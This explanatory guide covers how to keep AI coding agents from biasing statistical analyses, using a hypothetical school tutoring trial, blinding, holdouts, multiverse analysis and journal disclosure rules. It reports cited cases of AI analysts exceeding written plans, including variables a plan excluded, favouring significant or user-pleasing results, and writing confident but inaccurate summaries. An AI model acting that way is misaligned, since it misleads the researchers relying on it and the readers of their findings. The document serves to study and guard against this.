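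Written plans did not limit what AI analysts ran. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* reports that Claude Code exceeded its plan in every run of the immigration experiment, averaging about 53 specifications against about 20 planned. Codex kept to its plans on average, but its individual runs ranged from 2 to 58 specifications. Part of Claude Code's excess was planned, because the planned figures count only combinations of outcome and immigration measure, while most of its plans also listed robustness checks, such as leaving out one country at a time. Extra analyses do little harm if the verdict depends only on the primary one. The teacher should therefore set the decision rule and apply it herself, because Claude Code left such a rule out of most of its plans when told to seek support.

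Preregistration is weaker when the data are already public. Researchers can submit a Registered Report before looking at existing data, but a journal usually cannot verify that they have not looked. An AI analyst can fit 100 specifications in about 15 minutes, so a researcher could find a result and register it the same day. The model's training data may also include published results from the same dataset. A plan still limits later changes, but it no longer proves that the choices came before the results. To show that they did, researchers who use a model to label texts can commit to using one that does not exist yet, but researchers with an old dataset may have to wait for new data.

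### Step 2: Word the request neutrally

The teacher asks the assistant to estimate the effect defined in the plan and report it whatever its size or sign. She doesn't mention the result she hopes for or use words such as "compelling" and "interesting". This avoids the directional framing that changed the hospital-merger estimates.

Asking an assistant to be cautious does not reliably offset a request for a compelling finding. Gunsilius and colleagues asked models for such a finding but also told them to explain their choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was. GPT-6-Luna still reported a significant result nearly every time, although there was no effect to find.

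The assistant could also infer what result she hopes for from an earlier conversation, a grant application in the same folder or a file called "tutoring_success". She should start a new session with only the data, a description of the variables and the plan. I base this advice on general principles and know of no test of it.

 Neutral wording also leaves the model's own beliefs in place, such as those that made Claude Opus 4.8 treat alcohol and vaccines differently.

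### Step 3: Hide the answer until the code is final

*Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* defines a blind analysis as a measurement made without looking at the answer. The physicist Dunnington, for example, measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass without knowing the exact value of one angle in his apparatus, which he measured only when he was ready to publish. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) describes a group that claimed to have discovered free quarks, meaning quarks outside the larger particles that normally contain them. Luis Alvarez suggested that the group analyse its data blind, and it published no further results on free quarks.

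In the simplest version, the school has a colleague rename the groups A and B and keep the key. The assistant then cannot tell which results favour tutoring, unless the file also records attendance at tutoring sessions. But it can still search for a significant difference in either direction.

Shuffling the group labels among the pupils also prevents that. The assistant writes and debugs all its code on the shuffled file, and the teacher runs the code with the real labels only after freezing it. Shuffling the labels is better than shuffling the scores because it preserves the link between last year's marks and this year's. The STAR collaboration, a physics experiment, used a similar three-stage procedure. According to *Methods for a blind analysis of isobar data* (2019), its analysts committed their code to a repository before the final pass over the unblinded data, so that others could see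 any changes.

Blinding also makes it safer to repair a plan. In *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule*, a psychology study, the analyst found an inconsistency in the preregistered plan and resolved it while the data were still blinded, so the result could not have influenced the repair. After unblinding, the team found and corrected a small coding error. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) notes that blinding does not guarantee a correct result, and that nobody should publish a known error just because the analysis was blind. The teacher could fix such errors and report the result with and without the correction.

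Blinding works less well without random assignment. If the school had tutored students who volunteered, an analyst could pick a comparison group that had low marks last year and expect a favourable result without seeing any new scores. *Treatment Effect Bias from Sample Snooping* (2020) shows that in many scenarios, analysts who cannot see outcomes may produce about as much bias as those who can.

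The case for blinding AI analysts rests on principle and on experience with human analysts. Yang found that models analysed the same records differently under different labels, which suggests that neutral labels would help. But an agent that can open files might find the key to the labels, so the colleague should keep it on another computer.

### Step 4: Hold back part of the data

The planned maths analysis needs no holdout, but the teacher may also want the assistant to look for something unexpected. She can give it the data for 50 pupils from each group and hold back the other 100 pupils. The assistant can search its data without limit and propose one finding, which she tests once on the held-back pupils. If tutoring has no effect, that test has a 5% false positive rate however long the assistant searched. Testing on fewer pupils lowers the power to detect a 3-point benefit from 84% to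 56%.

Running the chosen analysis on fresh data removes the effect of the search that led to it. Gunsilius and colleagues took the analysis code that GPT-6-Luna had chosen and ran it on new simulated data with no true effect. The code gave significant results only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time.

*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) tested a holdout on a real forecasting problem. In three separate searches, Claude Code made 661 attempts to find a better way of combining forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. The winning methods had typical errors 14%, 49% and 19% below those of a simple average of the forecasts. On later data, which Shin added only after the searches had ended, the first two methods still had smaller errors than the simple average, by about 5% and 19%, but the third had errors 9% larger. With only 36 quarters of later data, none of these differences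 was statistically significant. Shin also warns that a model may have learned about the holdout period in training, even if the data were never in its folder.

A holdout loses its value with repeated use. If the first finding fails in the held-out pupils' data and the teacher asks for another, that data has begun to influence the search, and each further test on it adds another chance of a false positive.

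Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets an analyst reuse a holdout safely. The analyst cannot see the holdout directly. She submits a quantity scaled from 0 to 1, such as whether a pupil passed, and the algorithm compares its average in the holdout with its average in the rest of the data. If the averages are close, the algorithm confirms only that they agree. If they are not, the finding was overfitted, and the algorithm returns the holdout average with random noise added. Each answer reveals so little about the holdout that the analyst cannot gradually fit her claims to it.

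The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with n, the number of people in the holdout, as long as the number of overfitted claims grows no faster than n². These are growth rates, so they don't guarantee that a holdout of 100 pupils could support 10,000 overfitted claims. In a sample that small, the noise might well hide a 3-point effect. An AI analyst could also reach the limit on overfitted claims much faster than a person. Dwork and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data, not on AI analysts.

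### Step 5: Run the same request on scrambled data

Before the real analysis, a colleague makes 40 copies of the data and shuffles the group labels in each, which removes any real connection between the labels and the scores. The teacher gives each copy to a new session with exactly the request she plans to use, and counts how often the assistant reports a benefit. A fixed analysis would report one about once in 40 runs. If the assistant reports a benefit 12 times, its false positive rate in the wanted direction is about 30%, although the true rate could be from 17% to 47%. At the price Miao and colleagues paid per run, the check would cost about $67.

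The same runs can provide a p-value for the whole procedure, including any searching. If two of the 40 shuffled runs produce a Z-statistic at least as large as the one from the real data, the p-value is (2 + 1)/(40 + 1), or 0.07. This calculation follows from the theory of permutation tests and requires the assistant to treat real and shuffled data alike.

Experimenters have used shuffled data to expose bias in AI analysts. Gunsilius and colleagues tested placebo treatments, and Miao and colleagues found that the estimates from their two camps of AI analysts differed by 0.008 on shuffled immigration data, compared with 0.020 on the real data.

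The copies must look genuine. In early trials by Gunsilius and colleagues, agents noticed that altered datasets did not match their descriptions and spent part of the analysis trying to reconcile them. The check also cannot detect bias in the comparison itself. If the school had tutored volunteers, shuffling would erase the difference between volunteers and other pupils, so a badly biased study would pass.

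Shuffling also does not show whether an assistant plays down real effects. To test that, the colleague could add 3 points to the maths scores of the pupils labelled as tutored in some copies and count how often the assistant finds the benefit.

Gunsilius and colleagues also offer a correction for an analysis that an agent has already chosen. They multiply the reported p-value by λ, the selection multiplier from their reruns on random subsets. In simulated trials with no effect, this cut GPT-6-Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. But the corrected test detected a real effect only 50% of the time, compared with 79% for a test fixed in advance. The subsets in those trials were a tenth of the full sample, which would be 20 pupils here, so the teacher would do better to fix her plan in advance.

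### Step 6: Repeat the request with opposite framings

The teacher can also run ten sessions in which she says she wants to show that tutoring works, and ten in which she says she wants to show that it wastes money. She compares both the estimates and the verdicts, because in the immigration experiment Claude Code's verdicts changed while its estimates barely did. If estimates from sessions with the same wording have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a gap of less than about 0.4 points between the two averages could be chance. Whatever she finds, she still reports the planned analysis, because otherwise she could pick the result she prefers from the 20 extra runs.

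This comparison exposed large biases in older models, but passing it is weaker evidence against bias in newer ones. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the persona experiment on immigration. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average Z-statistics of the two camps differed by 4.5 in the expected direction. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, the gaps were 0.4 and 0.2 in the opposite direction.

GPT-6-Luna still favoured significant results. When Gunsilius and colleagues asked it for the most compelling finding for a think tank, it led with the same negative effect in 13 of 20 runs for a pro-immigration client and 11 of 20 runs for an anti-immigration client. Yet the model was 2.4 times as likely to choose that analysis when its result was at least as significant as the one first reported. Comparing opposite framings can reveal a bias toward the user's view, but not a preference for significance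 that appears under both, which the scrambled data in step 5 can reveal.

### Step 7: Keep every prompt, script and discarded result

The teacher saves the full record of every session, including those she abandons, with the model version and settings. The scientific publisher Frontiers gives similar advice in *High-impact AI in analysis, code and statistics* and also recommends recording any decision that AI influenced. Saving only the final scripts is not enough because they can leave out earlier analyses. In the fast-food experiment, 97.9% of GPT-6-Luna's reruns analysed the data before writing any script to a file.

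Shin's setup automatically logs every attempt, including crashes and discarded versions. The agent may edit one script but not the code that scores it. The log showed that the searches had drifted from the assigned method. Shin had told the agent not to combine that method with others, but had also encouraged "more radical approaches" when progress stalled. File permissions constrain an agent more reliably than written instructions, so the teacher should make the plan and the data read-only.

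A log lets someone else see that the assistant tried all three outcomes, though it does not prevent a biased search. It can also be incomplete. OpenAI's models return only summaries of their internal reasoning, so the log may omit some comparisons between results, and a user can delete a session.

### Step 8: Have a person check where agents fail

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, gives the most detailed guide to what a person should check. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 data on 7,802 eyes treated for a disease that damages central vision, and compared its work with a published analysis. Of the 27 runs, Claude only proposed research questions in nine, wrote and carried out its own plan in nine, and followed a plan from the researchers in nine. Seventeen of the 18 runs that included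 an analysis ran to completion.

Good plans did not guarantee good code. The two best plans the model wrote led to the worst analyses. When the researchers supplied a detailed plan that explicitly excluded the number of injections from the main model, all eight completed runs included it anyway. In four of those runs, this weakened the estimated link between better initial vision and reaching good vision later. The hazard ratio fell from 1.43 to between 1.22 and 1.26, where 1 means no link.

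| Error by the AI analyst | What to check | In the tutoring trial |
|---|---|---|
| Left out 184 eyes because of a wrongly coded cut-off | Number of cases, and the inclusion rule in the code | 200 pupils, 100 in each group |
| Included a variable that the plan excluded | Model formula against the plan, term by term | Assigned group and last year's mark only |
| Split the records into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949 | Number of rows before fitting the model | One row per pupil |
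| Reversed the direction of an effect and explained it confidently | Direction against the raw data | Average maths score in each group |

Repeating the analysis would not have exposed the first error, because all six runs in two of the three modes of using Claude contained it. The written summaries were also unreliable. Only eight of 17 were fully satisfactory, and one included a claim that a drug was superior on an outcome for which the published study had found no difference.

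None of the original runs tested the assumptions behind its main model. When the researchers later asked for such tests, the agent ran them in 17 of 18 runs. The teacher should therefore include them in her plan. The published analysis violated some of these assumptions, so it is an imperfect standard for judging the agent.

This was a small study of one older model on one cleaned dataset, and it measured mistakes rather than bias toward a user's hopes. But people's hopes can determine which mistakes they find. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* describes a team that hid an exact value from itself partly because it feared "slackening of analysis effort" once the answer began to match expectations. So whoever checks the school's code should do most of the checking while the group labels are still shuffled, before anyone knows whether an error helps or hurts the case for tutoring.

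## Judging a finished analysis

Suppose a reviewer receives the paper on the school's finished trial. It reports that tutoring raised maths scores by 3 points (p = 0.03), describes one regression, and comes with code that reproduces the result. The reviewer did not see the analysis being done, so she has to judge from the paper, and perhaps the data, whether the analyst chose this regression beforehand or picked it from a hundred attempts.

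### Why checking one specification is not enough

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) lists three jobs that a scientist would give an AI auditor: checking the code, checking that the reported result follows from the code, and checking the data. A result chosen from many analyses can pass all three checks. If one analyst runs a single regression, and another runs 100 and reports only that same regression, their papers, code and data may be identical, although the second analyst's false positive rate is much higher. Neither paper contains an error, so checking for errors cannot distinguish them.

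Readers also seldom think of alternatives themselves. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people what they believed about a data analysis question, showed them analyses by an AI agent, and asked again. People who saw a single analysis with an extreme result relied on it too heavily, and they rarely suggested a specific alternative when asked what they would try next. Those who saw several analyses ended up with beliefs closer to the median of all the results. Showing nine analyses instead of three added little. The median is not necessarily correct, but these readers at least knew that other analyses gave different results.

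### Drawing up a multiverse

A multiverse analysis repeats an estimate under every combination of defensible choices. In the tutoring trial, an analyst could keep or drop the absentees, adjust for last year's marks or not, and allow for shared tutors in the standard error or not. These three choices give eight specifications.

Real studies involve many more choices. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, had AI agents examine 324 papers that reuse 13 natural experiments, which are events such as new laws that affect some firms and not others. The agents found a median of 26 choices per paper, with 215 options between them. One agent then rated every option against three conditions from earlier work by Simonsohn and colleagues: a specification must be consistent with the paper's claim, statistically valid, and not redundant with the others.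 It rated 21% of the options invalid, and one common reason was that they controlled for a variable that the treatment affects.

The same agent selected the four to eight choices that seemed most consequential and combined their remaining options, which gave a median of 192 specifications per paper. It also fixed the method of calculating p-values. It did all this before any agent had estimated an alternative specification, because someone who already knows the results can choose specifications that favor the result they want.

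An author can change the share of specifications that support a result by choosing which ones to include. Suppose the benefit of tutoring is significant only when the analyst drops the absentees, which happens in four of the eight specifications, or 50%. The author could replace "drop the absentees" with five attendance cut-offs, requiring pupils to attend 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of their sessions. The benefit would then hold in 20 of 24 specifications, or 83%. A strict reviewer would call most of those cut-offs redundant. She might also reject all of them, because pupils in the comparison group have no sessions to skip, and the benefit would then hold in none of the four remaining specifications.

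*ForkSCOPE* cites Del Giudice and Gangestad's argument that most multiverse analyses include alternatives without justifying why they are non-arbitrary. A hostile critic can exploit this too, by adding noisy measures until a real effect disappears. Gao and Xiao checked how much their own exclusions mattered. Their agents had excluded at least one of the original authors' options in 259 of the 324 papers. Where a paper claimed an effect in a particular direction, restoring those options raised the average share of specifications that supported the claim from 23% to 26%. The exclusions therefore lowered support slightly, but they do not explain why it was so low.

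### Reading a specification curve

A specification curve plots all the estimates from lowest to highest, usually with their confidence intervals, above a grid that marks which options each specification used. The curve always rises because the estimates are sorted, so its slope alone means little. Readers can learn more from where the curve crosses zero and where the published estimate falls on it. Marks that bunch together at one end of a row in the grid identify a choice that drives the result.

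The grid matters because an overall percentage can hide sharp disagreement between methods. In one paper that Gao and Xiao examined, about a state law adopted at different dates, the claim held in 61% of specifications. The multiverse included three estimators, and the claim held in 100% of specifications with the first, 81% with the second and 2% with the third. A single choice was decisive in 50 of the 306 claims about an effect in a particular direction, meaning that the claim held in at least half of specifications under one option and at most 10% under another.

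A specification curve full of significant results can still come from one lucky sample. If tutoring has no effect and the estimates from 100 specifications have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, at least half of them will be significant in the same direction about 4% of the time. If the specifications were independent, this would practically never happen. A reviewer who has the data can shuffle the group labels many times, redraw the whole curve after each shuffle, and count how often the results are at least as strong as the original ones.

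Most papers instead offer a robustness table, in which the authors change one choice at a time. Such tables tend to make the result look more robust than it is. Among the claims whose main estimates Gao and Xiao could reproduce, the paper's own specification supported the claim in 81% of cases. Average support fell to 64% with one choice changed and to 47% with three or more. The papers also did not mention 42% of the choices that an agent judged most threatening to their claims, and gave a reason or a check for only 7%.

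Low support does not prove that a claim is false. Gao and Xiao point out that a true effect can lose significance under analysis choices that add noise. On average, 25% of specifications had the published sign and a p-value below 0.10, but 68% had the published sign regardless of p-value. Gao and Xiao's agents also had to rebuild the data for nearly all the papers, and reproduced only 42% of the main estimates. Support averaged 14% for the claims they could not reproduce and 41% for the others, so some of the apparent fragility probably comes from differences between the rebuilt data and the originals.

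### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a number for how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run on the same data. They call it the m-value:

m = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t₀), Pr(T ≥ t₀)}

Here t₀ is the reported result, such as a Z-statistic, and T is the result of an analysis path (a complete specification) drawn at random from a reference set of defensible paths.

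Suppose the reference set for the tutoring trial contains 1,000 paths, and 12 of them give a result at least as high as the published one. The m-value is 2 × 12/1,000, or 0.024. The doubling allows for results that are unusually low as well as unusually high, as in a two-sided p-value. If the paths were independent, the standard error of this m-value would be 2 × √(0.012 × 0.988/1,000), or about 0.007. The true uncertainty is larger, because paths from the same run resemble one another. If all 12 came from a single run, the estimate would be very unreliable.

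A p-value describes how the results of one analysis would vary across different samples of pupils, while an m-value describes how results vary across analyses of the same pupils. Miao and colleagues call a result with a low p-value and a high m-value a robust signal, and one with low values of both analysis-fragile. The term "robust signal" overstates what the two values show. If the school had tutored volunteers, nearly every specification might show a significant benefit even if tutoring had no effect, and the published one would then have a high m-value.

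They build the reference set with a method called the Agentic Bootstrap. A language model writes personas with opposing beliefs and a neutral one, and every specification that passes review goes into the set, whichever persona produced it. The method includes opposing beliefs because they lead analysts to try analyses that a neutral analyst might never try. For the immigration question, the set was the 4,392 reviewed specifications from the persona experiment. It cost about $100 and can be reused for every claim about the same question.

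The middle 95% of these paths had Z-statistics from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support a strongly negative effect or a clearly positive one. Measured in effect sizes, this range was about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis.

Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 estimates from 42 of the human teams. If those estimates had been random draws from the reference set, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did, as did 40% of the statistically significant ones. Significant results lie toward the edges of the range anyway, so the right benchmark for the 40% is the rate among the AI analysts' own significant results, which was 16.7%. The human rate was 2.4 times as high.

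Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting, but standard errors that are too small could also explain it. Their percentages imply that about 34% of the human estimates were significant, compared with about 30% of the AI analysts', so the human teams' significant results were more extreme but not much more frequent. Treating respondents in the same country as independent would inflate the Z-statistics, much as ignoring shared tutors would. The AI analysts had an AI agent to correct their standard errors, while the human estimates were used as reported. The excess may therefore partly reflect how the teams calculated uncertainty.

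### How far to trust an m-value

The m-value depends on who generates the reference set. In the tutoring example, the 12 paths in 1,000 might be an average over three equally large groups. Perhaps 2.4% of the paths from analysts who believe in tutoring reach the published result, compared with 1% from neutral analysts and 0.2% from sceptics. The m-value is 0.024 if the reference set includes all three groups, 0.048 if it includes only the believers and 0.004 if it includes only the sceptics. An author could also encourage the agents to try wilder analyses until her own result looked ordinary.

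Miao and colleagues accept that an m-value is meaningful only relative to a declared reference set, and say that researchers must fix and report the models, personas and prompts behind it. They also rebuilt the immigration set with a different agent system and model, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4. The human estimates ranked in nearly the same order under both sets, with a correlation of 0.93, and for 93% of them the m-values fell on the same side of 0.05. If each set had given m-values below 0.05 to a random 13.5% of estimates, that figure would have been 77%, so 93% is far above chance but less impressive than it looks.

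Two systems may agree because they share the same habits. About 20% of the human specifications used a type of statistical model that no AI analyst had used, and the type of model is only one of many choices in an analysis. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that language models may share blind spots from their training data. If so, the reference set will be too narrow, and a sound but unfamiliar analysis will look extreme.

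The most serious objection to the m-value is that an unusual specification may be the correct one. The m-value gives equal weight to every path that passes the review, whether it is excellent or barely acceptable. In Yang's experiment with medical records, Claude Opus 4.8 chose a mistaken analysis in 66% of the vaccine runs. If a reviewer had missed the mistake, the correct analysis would have been in the minority. Methods also improve, and some of the estimators that Gao and Xiao's agents preferred did not exist when researchers wrote many of the finance papers. The first paper to use one would have looked odd beside the others. Building the reference set with a second system does not help, because both systems may make the same conventional mistake. A low m-value is therefore a good reason to ask the authors to defend their specification, but not to reject the paper.

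### Choices that nobody listed

A list of options drawn up in advance covers only the choices that its author thought of. *ForkSCOPE* describes a method that starts from finished analyses instead. Language models go through each script and its written report, extract every decision from the code, and group decisions that do the same thing but have different names. They then sort these into forks, which are sets of rival options. Two options belong to different forks if one competent analyst could do both in a single script.

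The researchers tried this on the red-card question, using 204 of the AI analyses from Bertran and colleagues' experiment and scripts from 19 of the human teams. They extracted 3,946 decisions and sorted them into 317 forks. Bertran and colleagues had classified the AI analysts' decisions with a fixed list. ForkSCOPE recovered at least 91% of the decision points on a curated version of that list, but 60% of the most frequently reached decision points were missing from the curated list. These included searching for specifications outside the final script and switching off the software's warnings.

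Someone reading only the written reports could recover about 64% of the AI analysts' decisions and 53% of the human teams'. Between 7% and 9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the text, though that share roughly doubled when a different model did the reading. The decisions predicted an analysis's Z-statistic and verdict moderately well, but hardly predicted its odds ratio. The choice of standard error had the strongest association with the verdict, so a reviewer should check it early.

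This was a single case study, and it cost $804. Two independent attempts found the same 40 well-used forks, but repeated runs on identical input produced from 281 to 317 forks in total, so the rarely used ones are unreliable.

Bertran and colleagues suggest that a reviewer can also test whether unstated choices matter by giving AI analysts the published specification and letting them fill in whatever the paper leaves out. When Bertran and colleagues did this for one of the human red-card teams, the new estimates clustered around the original, so the missing details hardly mattered. However, the red-card results are well known, and the models may have been drawn toward an answer in their training data.

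### What AI auditors need to see

An auditor that reads only the paper is unlikely to detect that a result was selected. Luo and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for projects in which an AI-scientist system had picked its result by test score. Given only the paper, it flagged 32% of the projects with this fault and 25% of those without it. Given the code and logs as well, it flagged 67% of the projects with the fault and 27% of those without it.

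The extra material doubled the detection rate but did not reduce false alarms. If 10% of submissions had the fault, 12% of the flags would be correct with the paper alone, and 22% with the full record. Newer models may do better, but at similar rates a journal could use such an auditor only to decide which papers a person should examine.

Even with full transcripts, Bertran and colleagues' auditor did not remove the effect of the personas. An auditor also cannot find a search that the logs do not record. For example, an author can explore the data in one session, rerun the preferred analysis in another, and submit only the second log, which shows no sign of the search.

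### A reviewer's checklist

1. Look for a dated plan that names the main outcome, the specification and the decision rule, and compare it with the paper.
2. Ask how many analyses the authors and their AI tools ran, and request the logs of every session, including abandoned ones.
3. Read the code for choices that the paper omits, starting with standard errors, exclusions and missing data.
4. Pick the three choices most likely to change the result and ask for estimates with all of them changed at once.
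5. If there is a multiverse, find out who chose the options and whether they had seen the results. Remove near-copies, then check whether one choice decides the outcome.
6. If there is an m-value, check which models, personas and review rules produced the reference set, and ask the authors to justify an unusual specification on its merits.
7. Consider whether every specification shares a flaw, such as a comparison group that differed from the start.

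## What journals, funders and integrity bodies ask for

A reviewer can ask an author for session logs and discarded results, but she has little power to get them unless a journal or funder requires them. Many journals now require authors to disclose that they used AI in their analysis. Fewer ask for the prompts, and none of the AI policies described below requires authors to report how many specifications the AI tried.

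### Rules on AI in analysis

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), although the committee can't enforce them. Under its *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2025), authors who use AI for data collection, analysis or figures should describe this in the methods section. In January 2026 the committee added a section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, under which authors should disclose which tool they used and for what purpose. Humans are responsible for everything they submit. According to ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, journals may treat failure to disclose AI use as misconduct in some circumstances.

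ICMJE (2026) also allows editors to ask which authors had access to the data and took part in the analysis. A researcher who left the whole analysis to an AI might find that question hard to answer.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals in all fields, says that authors who use AI to collect or analyse data must disclose in the methods section which tool they used and how. It also holds them liable for any breach of publication ethics in the parts the tool produced.

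The medical publisher BMJ sets out similar rules in *AI use*. Authors should describe which technology they used, why, and for what task. They should also consider submitting a summary of the input, the output and how they checked the output. An editor may ask for more, and BMJ may reject a paper, or change it after publication, if the declaration is inadequate.

The European Commission's non-binding *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) are unusual in warning researchers about sycophancy. They apply to substantial uses of AI, such as interpreting a data analysis. The guidelines say researchers should explain how the tool affected the research, and they suggest including details such as its version and the date. Researchers should also share prompts and output "if relevant". The Commission, itself a research funder, recommends that funders require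 applicants to explain what role AI plays in the proposed work.

Some policies require more detail. PJOHNS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from a Philippine journal of ear, nose and throat surgery, requires the full prompt that generated the results, the time and date, and the tool's version. Journal instructions reproduced by the HMSOM Library, at an American medical school, go further for studies that use language models. Authors must give the prompts in sequence and describe any revisions they made after seeing the first output. They must also describe how AI contributed to specific parts of the study, for example by suggesting adjustment variables.

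The European Association of Science Editors (EASE) comes closest to asking about other specifications. EASE's *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024) says that a disclosure of AI use in analysis should ideally include "appropriate robustness and reliability indicators". It does not define these indicators, so an author could choose a few checks that support her result.

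| Policy | AI use in analysis | Model version | Prompts and output | Specifications tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Yes, in methods | Tool only | No | No |
| COPE | Yes, in methods | Tool only | No | No |
| European Commission | If substantial; non-binding | Suggested | If relevant | No |
| BMJ | Yes, in methods | Tool only | Summary suggested | No |
| PJOHNS | Yes | Yes | Full prompt | No |
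| HMSOM Library | Yes | Yes | Prompts, sequence and revisions | No |
| EASE | Strongly recommended | No | Left to editors | Robustness indicators, ideally |

### Working code and 99 missing specifications

Suppose a researcher writes in the methods section of the tutoring paper that she used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to analyse the data. She shares code that reproduces the 3-point benefit but does not mention that the AI fitted 100 specifications and that she discarded 99 of them.

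She has probably complied with the AI rules of ICMJE and COPE, because she named the tool and said what it did. An editor could argue that a search through 100 specifications is part of how she used the tool, but neither policy makes this explicit. Her statement falls short of the European Commission's voluntary guidelines, since the search clearly affected the result. A BMJ editor could ask for the input and output, but would first need a reason to suspect something.

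A rule requiring researchers to disclose their prompts would reveal only some searches for a desired result. If a researcher told the assistant to fit 100 specifications and pick the most convincing, the published prompt would show the search. If she asked for one analysis and then wrote "what else could we try?" nine times, her first prompt alone would not show it. The instructions that the HMSOM Library reproduces would cover this case, because they ask for the order of the prompts and any revisions.

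The rules she has most clearly broken are older and would apply equally if she had fitted the 100 specifications by hand. The ICMJE recommends that authors distinguish prespecified analyses from exploratory ones. CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials, covers any other analyses the researchers performed, including subgroup analyses. In its 2016 statement on p-values, the American Statistical Association advised researchers to disclose all the statistical analyses they conducted and all the p-values they computed. This is exactly what she failed to do, but the advice is not a condition of publication.

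Under ICMJE's rules, failing to mention the AI analyst might count as misconduct, but the AI section does not cover leaving out the 99 specifications. The missing specifications matter far more than the AI disclosure to a reader who wants to know whether tutoring works.

### Error, questionable practice or misconduct

Most definitions of research misconduct centre on fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. The American federal rule, which the Office of Research Integrity applies to research funded by the Public Health Service, defines falsification to include omitting results so that the research record misrepresents the research. A finding of misconduct also requires that the researcher departed significantly from accepted practice and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, so honest error does not count. The European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity, on which the Commission's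 guidelines draw, likewise treats omitting or suppressing results without justification as falsification.

If the teacher merely mentions that she believes in tutoring, and the assistant chooses a favourable specification without telling her, she has made an honest error. She still has to correct the paper if she finds out. The rule that authors answer for their AI tools makes them accountable for the result, but it does not settle whether they are guilty of misconduct.

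If she knows about the 100 specifications and reports one as though it were the only one, she is p-hacking. Researchers usually call this a questionable research practice, a category for conduct that damages the evidence but falls short of misconduct. The American definition of misconduct, read literally, could cover it, because she knowingly omitted results and so made the record misleading. But she could reply that a paper never includes every regression and that colleagues in her field do the same. It is harder to show that a bad practice departs from accepted practice when many researchers follow it.

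The case for misconduct becomes much stronger if she lies about the search, for example by claiming that she planned this specification in advance or by telling an editor who asks that she ran no others. Ordering the assistant to invent scores or alter pupils' records would be fabrication or falsification, regardless of who wrote the code.

Carelessness is the hardest case to judge. A researcher who knows that AI analysts sometimes make up results, and publishes the AI's numbers without running the code, could be reckless, not just mistaken. It is unclear how much checking is enough, and the Commission's advice to keep "a critical approach" to AI output does little to clarify this.

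AI may make it easier to prove that a researcher intended to bias an analysis. A researcher who searches for a desired result by hand may leave no record of her intent, but a saved prompt telling an assistant to select the results closest to the hypothesis is direct evidence of it. Dishonest researchers therefore have a reason to delete their logs, so a rule that only allows editors to request logs will be less effective against them.

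### What researchers propose

Bertran and colleagues argue that authors should publish their exact prompts as they would code and data, and accompany any AI-generated analysis with a specification curve or similar multiverse report. Readers could then check the prompts for framing that favors a particular result and use the curve to see whether the reported estimate is typical of those from other reasonable specifications.

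Authors need to report the number of runs as well as the prompt, because the same prompt can produce different analyses. An author who reports only the prompt could run a neutral one 20 times, keep the most favourable run and still publish the prompt truthfully.

The prompt history also matters for statistical corrections. Gunsilius and colleagues correct a p-value by rerunning the agent on subsets of the data, but they assume that the researcher fixed the prompt without reference to the data. If she revised it after seeing disappointing results, her choices introduce further selection that rerunning the agent with the final prompt would not reproduce.

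Miao and colleagues want reviewers to resample the analysis themselves and calculate the m-value of the published claim. This check does not depend on the author being honest about which analyses she tried. But later reviewers may be unable to repeat it exactly after the company that makes the model updates it.

*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) proposes starting with voluntary checks. Authors would run a multiverse analysis before submission. If another specification changed the conclusion, they would either explain why that specification was unsuitable or admit that the conclusion depended on their choice. In a more ambitious version, editors could commission the analysis and give referees a short list of the choices that matter most. Referees would still judge whether each alternative made sense.

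Authors with fragile results have the least reason to run voluntary checks. Checks by reviewers conflict with some current rules. The European Commission advises researchers to avoid substantial use of generative AI in peer review, partly to protect unpublished work. Under ICMJE's rules, reviewers should not upload a manuscript to an AI system that cannot assure confidentiality unless the authors explicitly permit it. A journal could avoid both problems by getting the authors' consent and running the agents on its own secure system.

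Reviewers may accept help from AI more readily than automated reviewing. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) cites survey results in which 57% of respondents accepted using AI to assist a human reviewer, while over 60% rejected having it write an initial review.

### How many authors disclose

Rules on prompts would achieve little if authors ignored them, and many seem to ignore existing rules on disclosing AI use. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 journals and found that 70% had AI policies, most of which required disclosure. They also searched the full text of 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 explicitly disclosed AI use. Signs of AI-assisted writing grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one.

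The 0.1% figure is not a compliance rate, because many of those authors did not use AI or used it in ways they did not have to report. But even if only one paper in ten needed a disclosure, 76 would be 1% of the 7,500 that should have had one. *When disclosure rules are not enough* notes that disclosure has been rising from this very low level.

Authors seem to disclose AI use more often when journals ask each of them directly. At some medical journals that ask, about 6% of submissions include a disclosure, mostly about help with language and much more rarely about data analysis. This may be partly because medical researchers use AI less for analysis than for language, but its use in analysis is common in other fields. A survey from early 2026, cited by Gunsilius and colleagues, found that 39% of economists regularly used coding agents.

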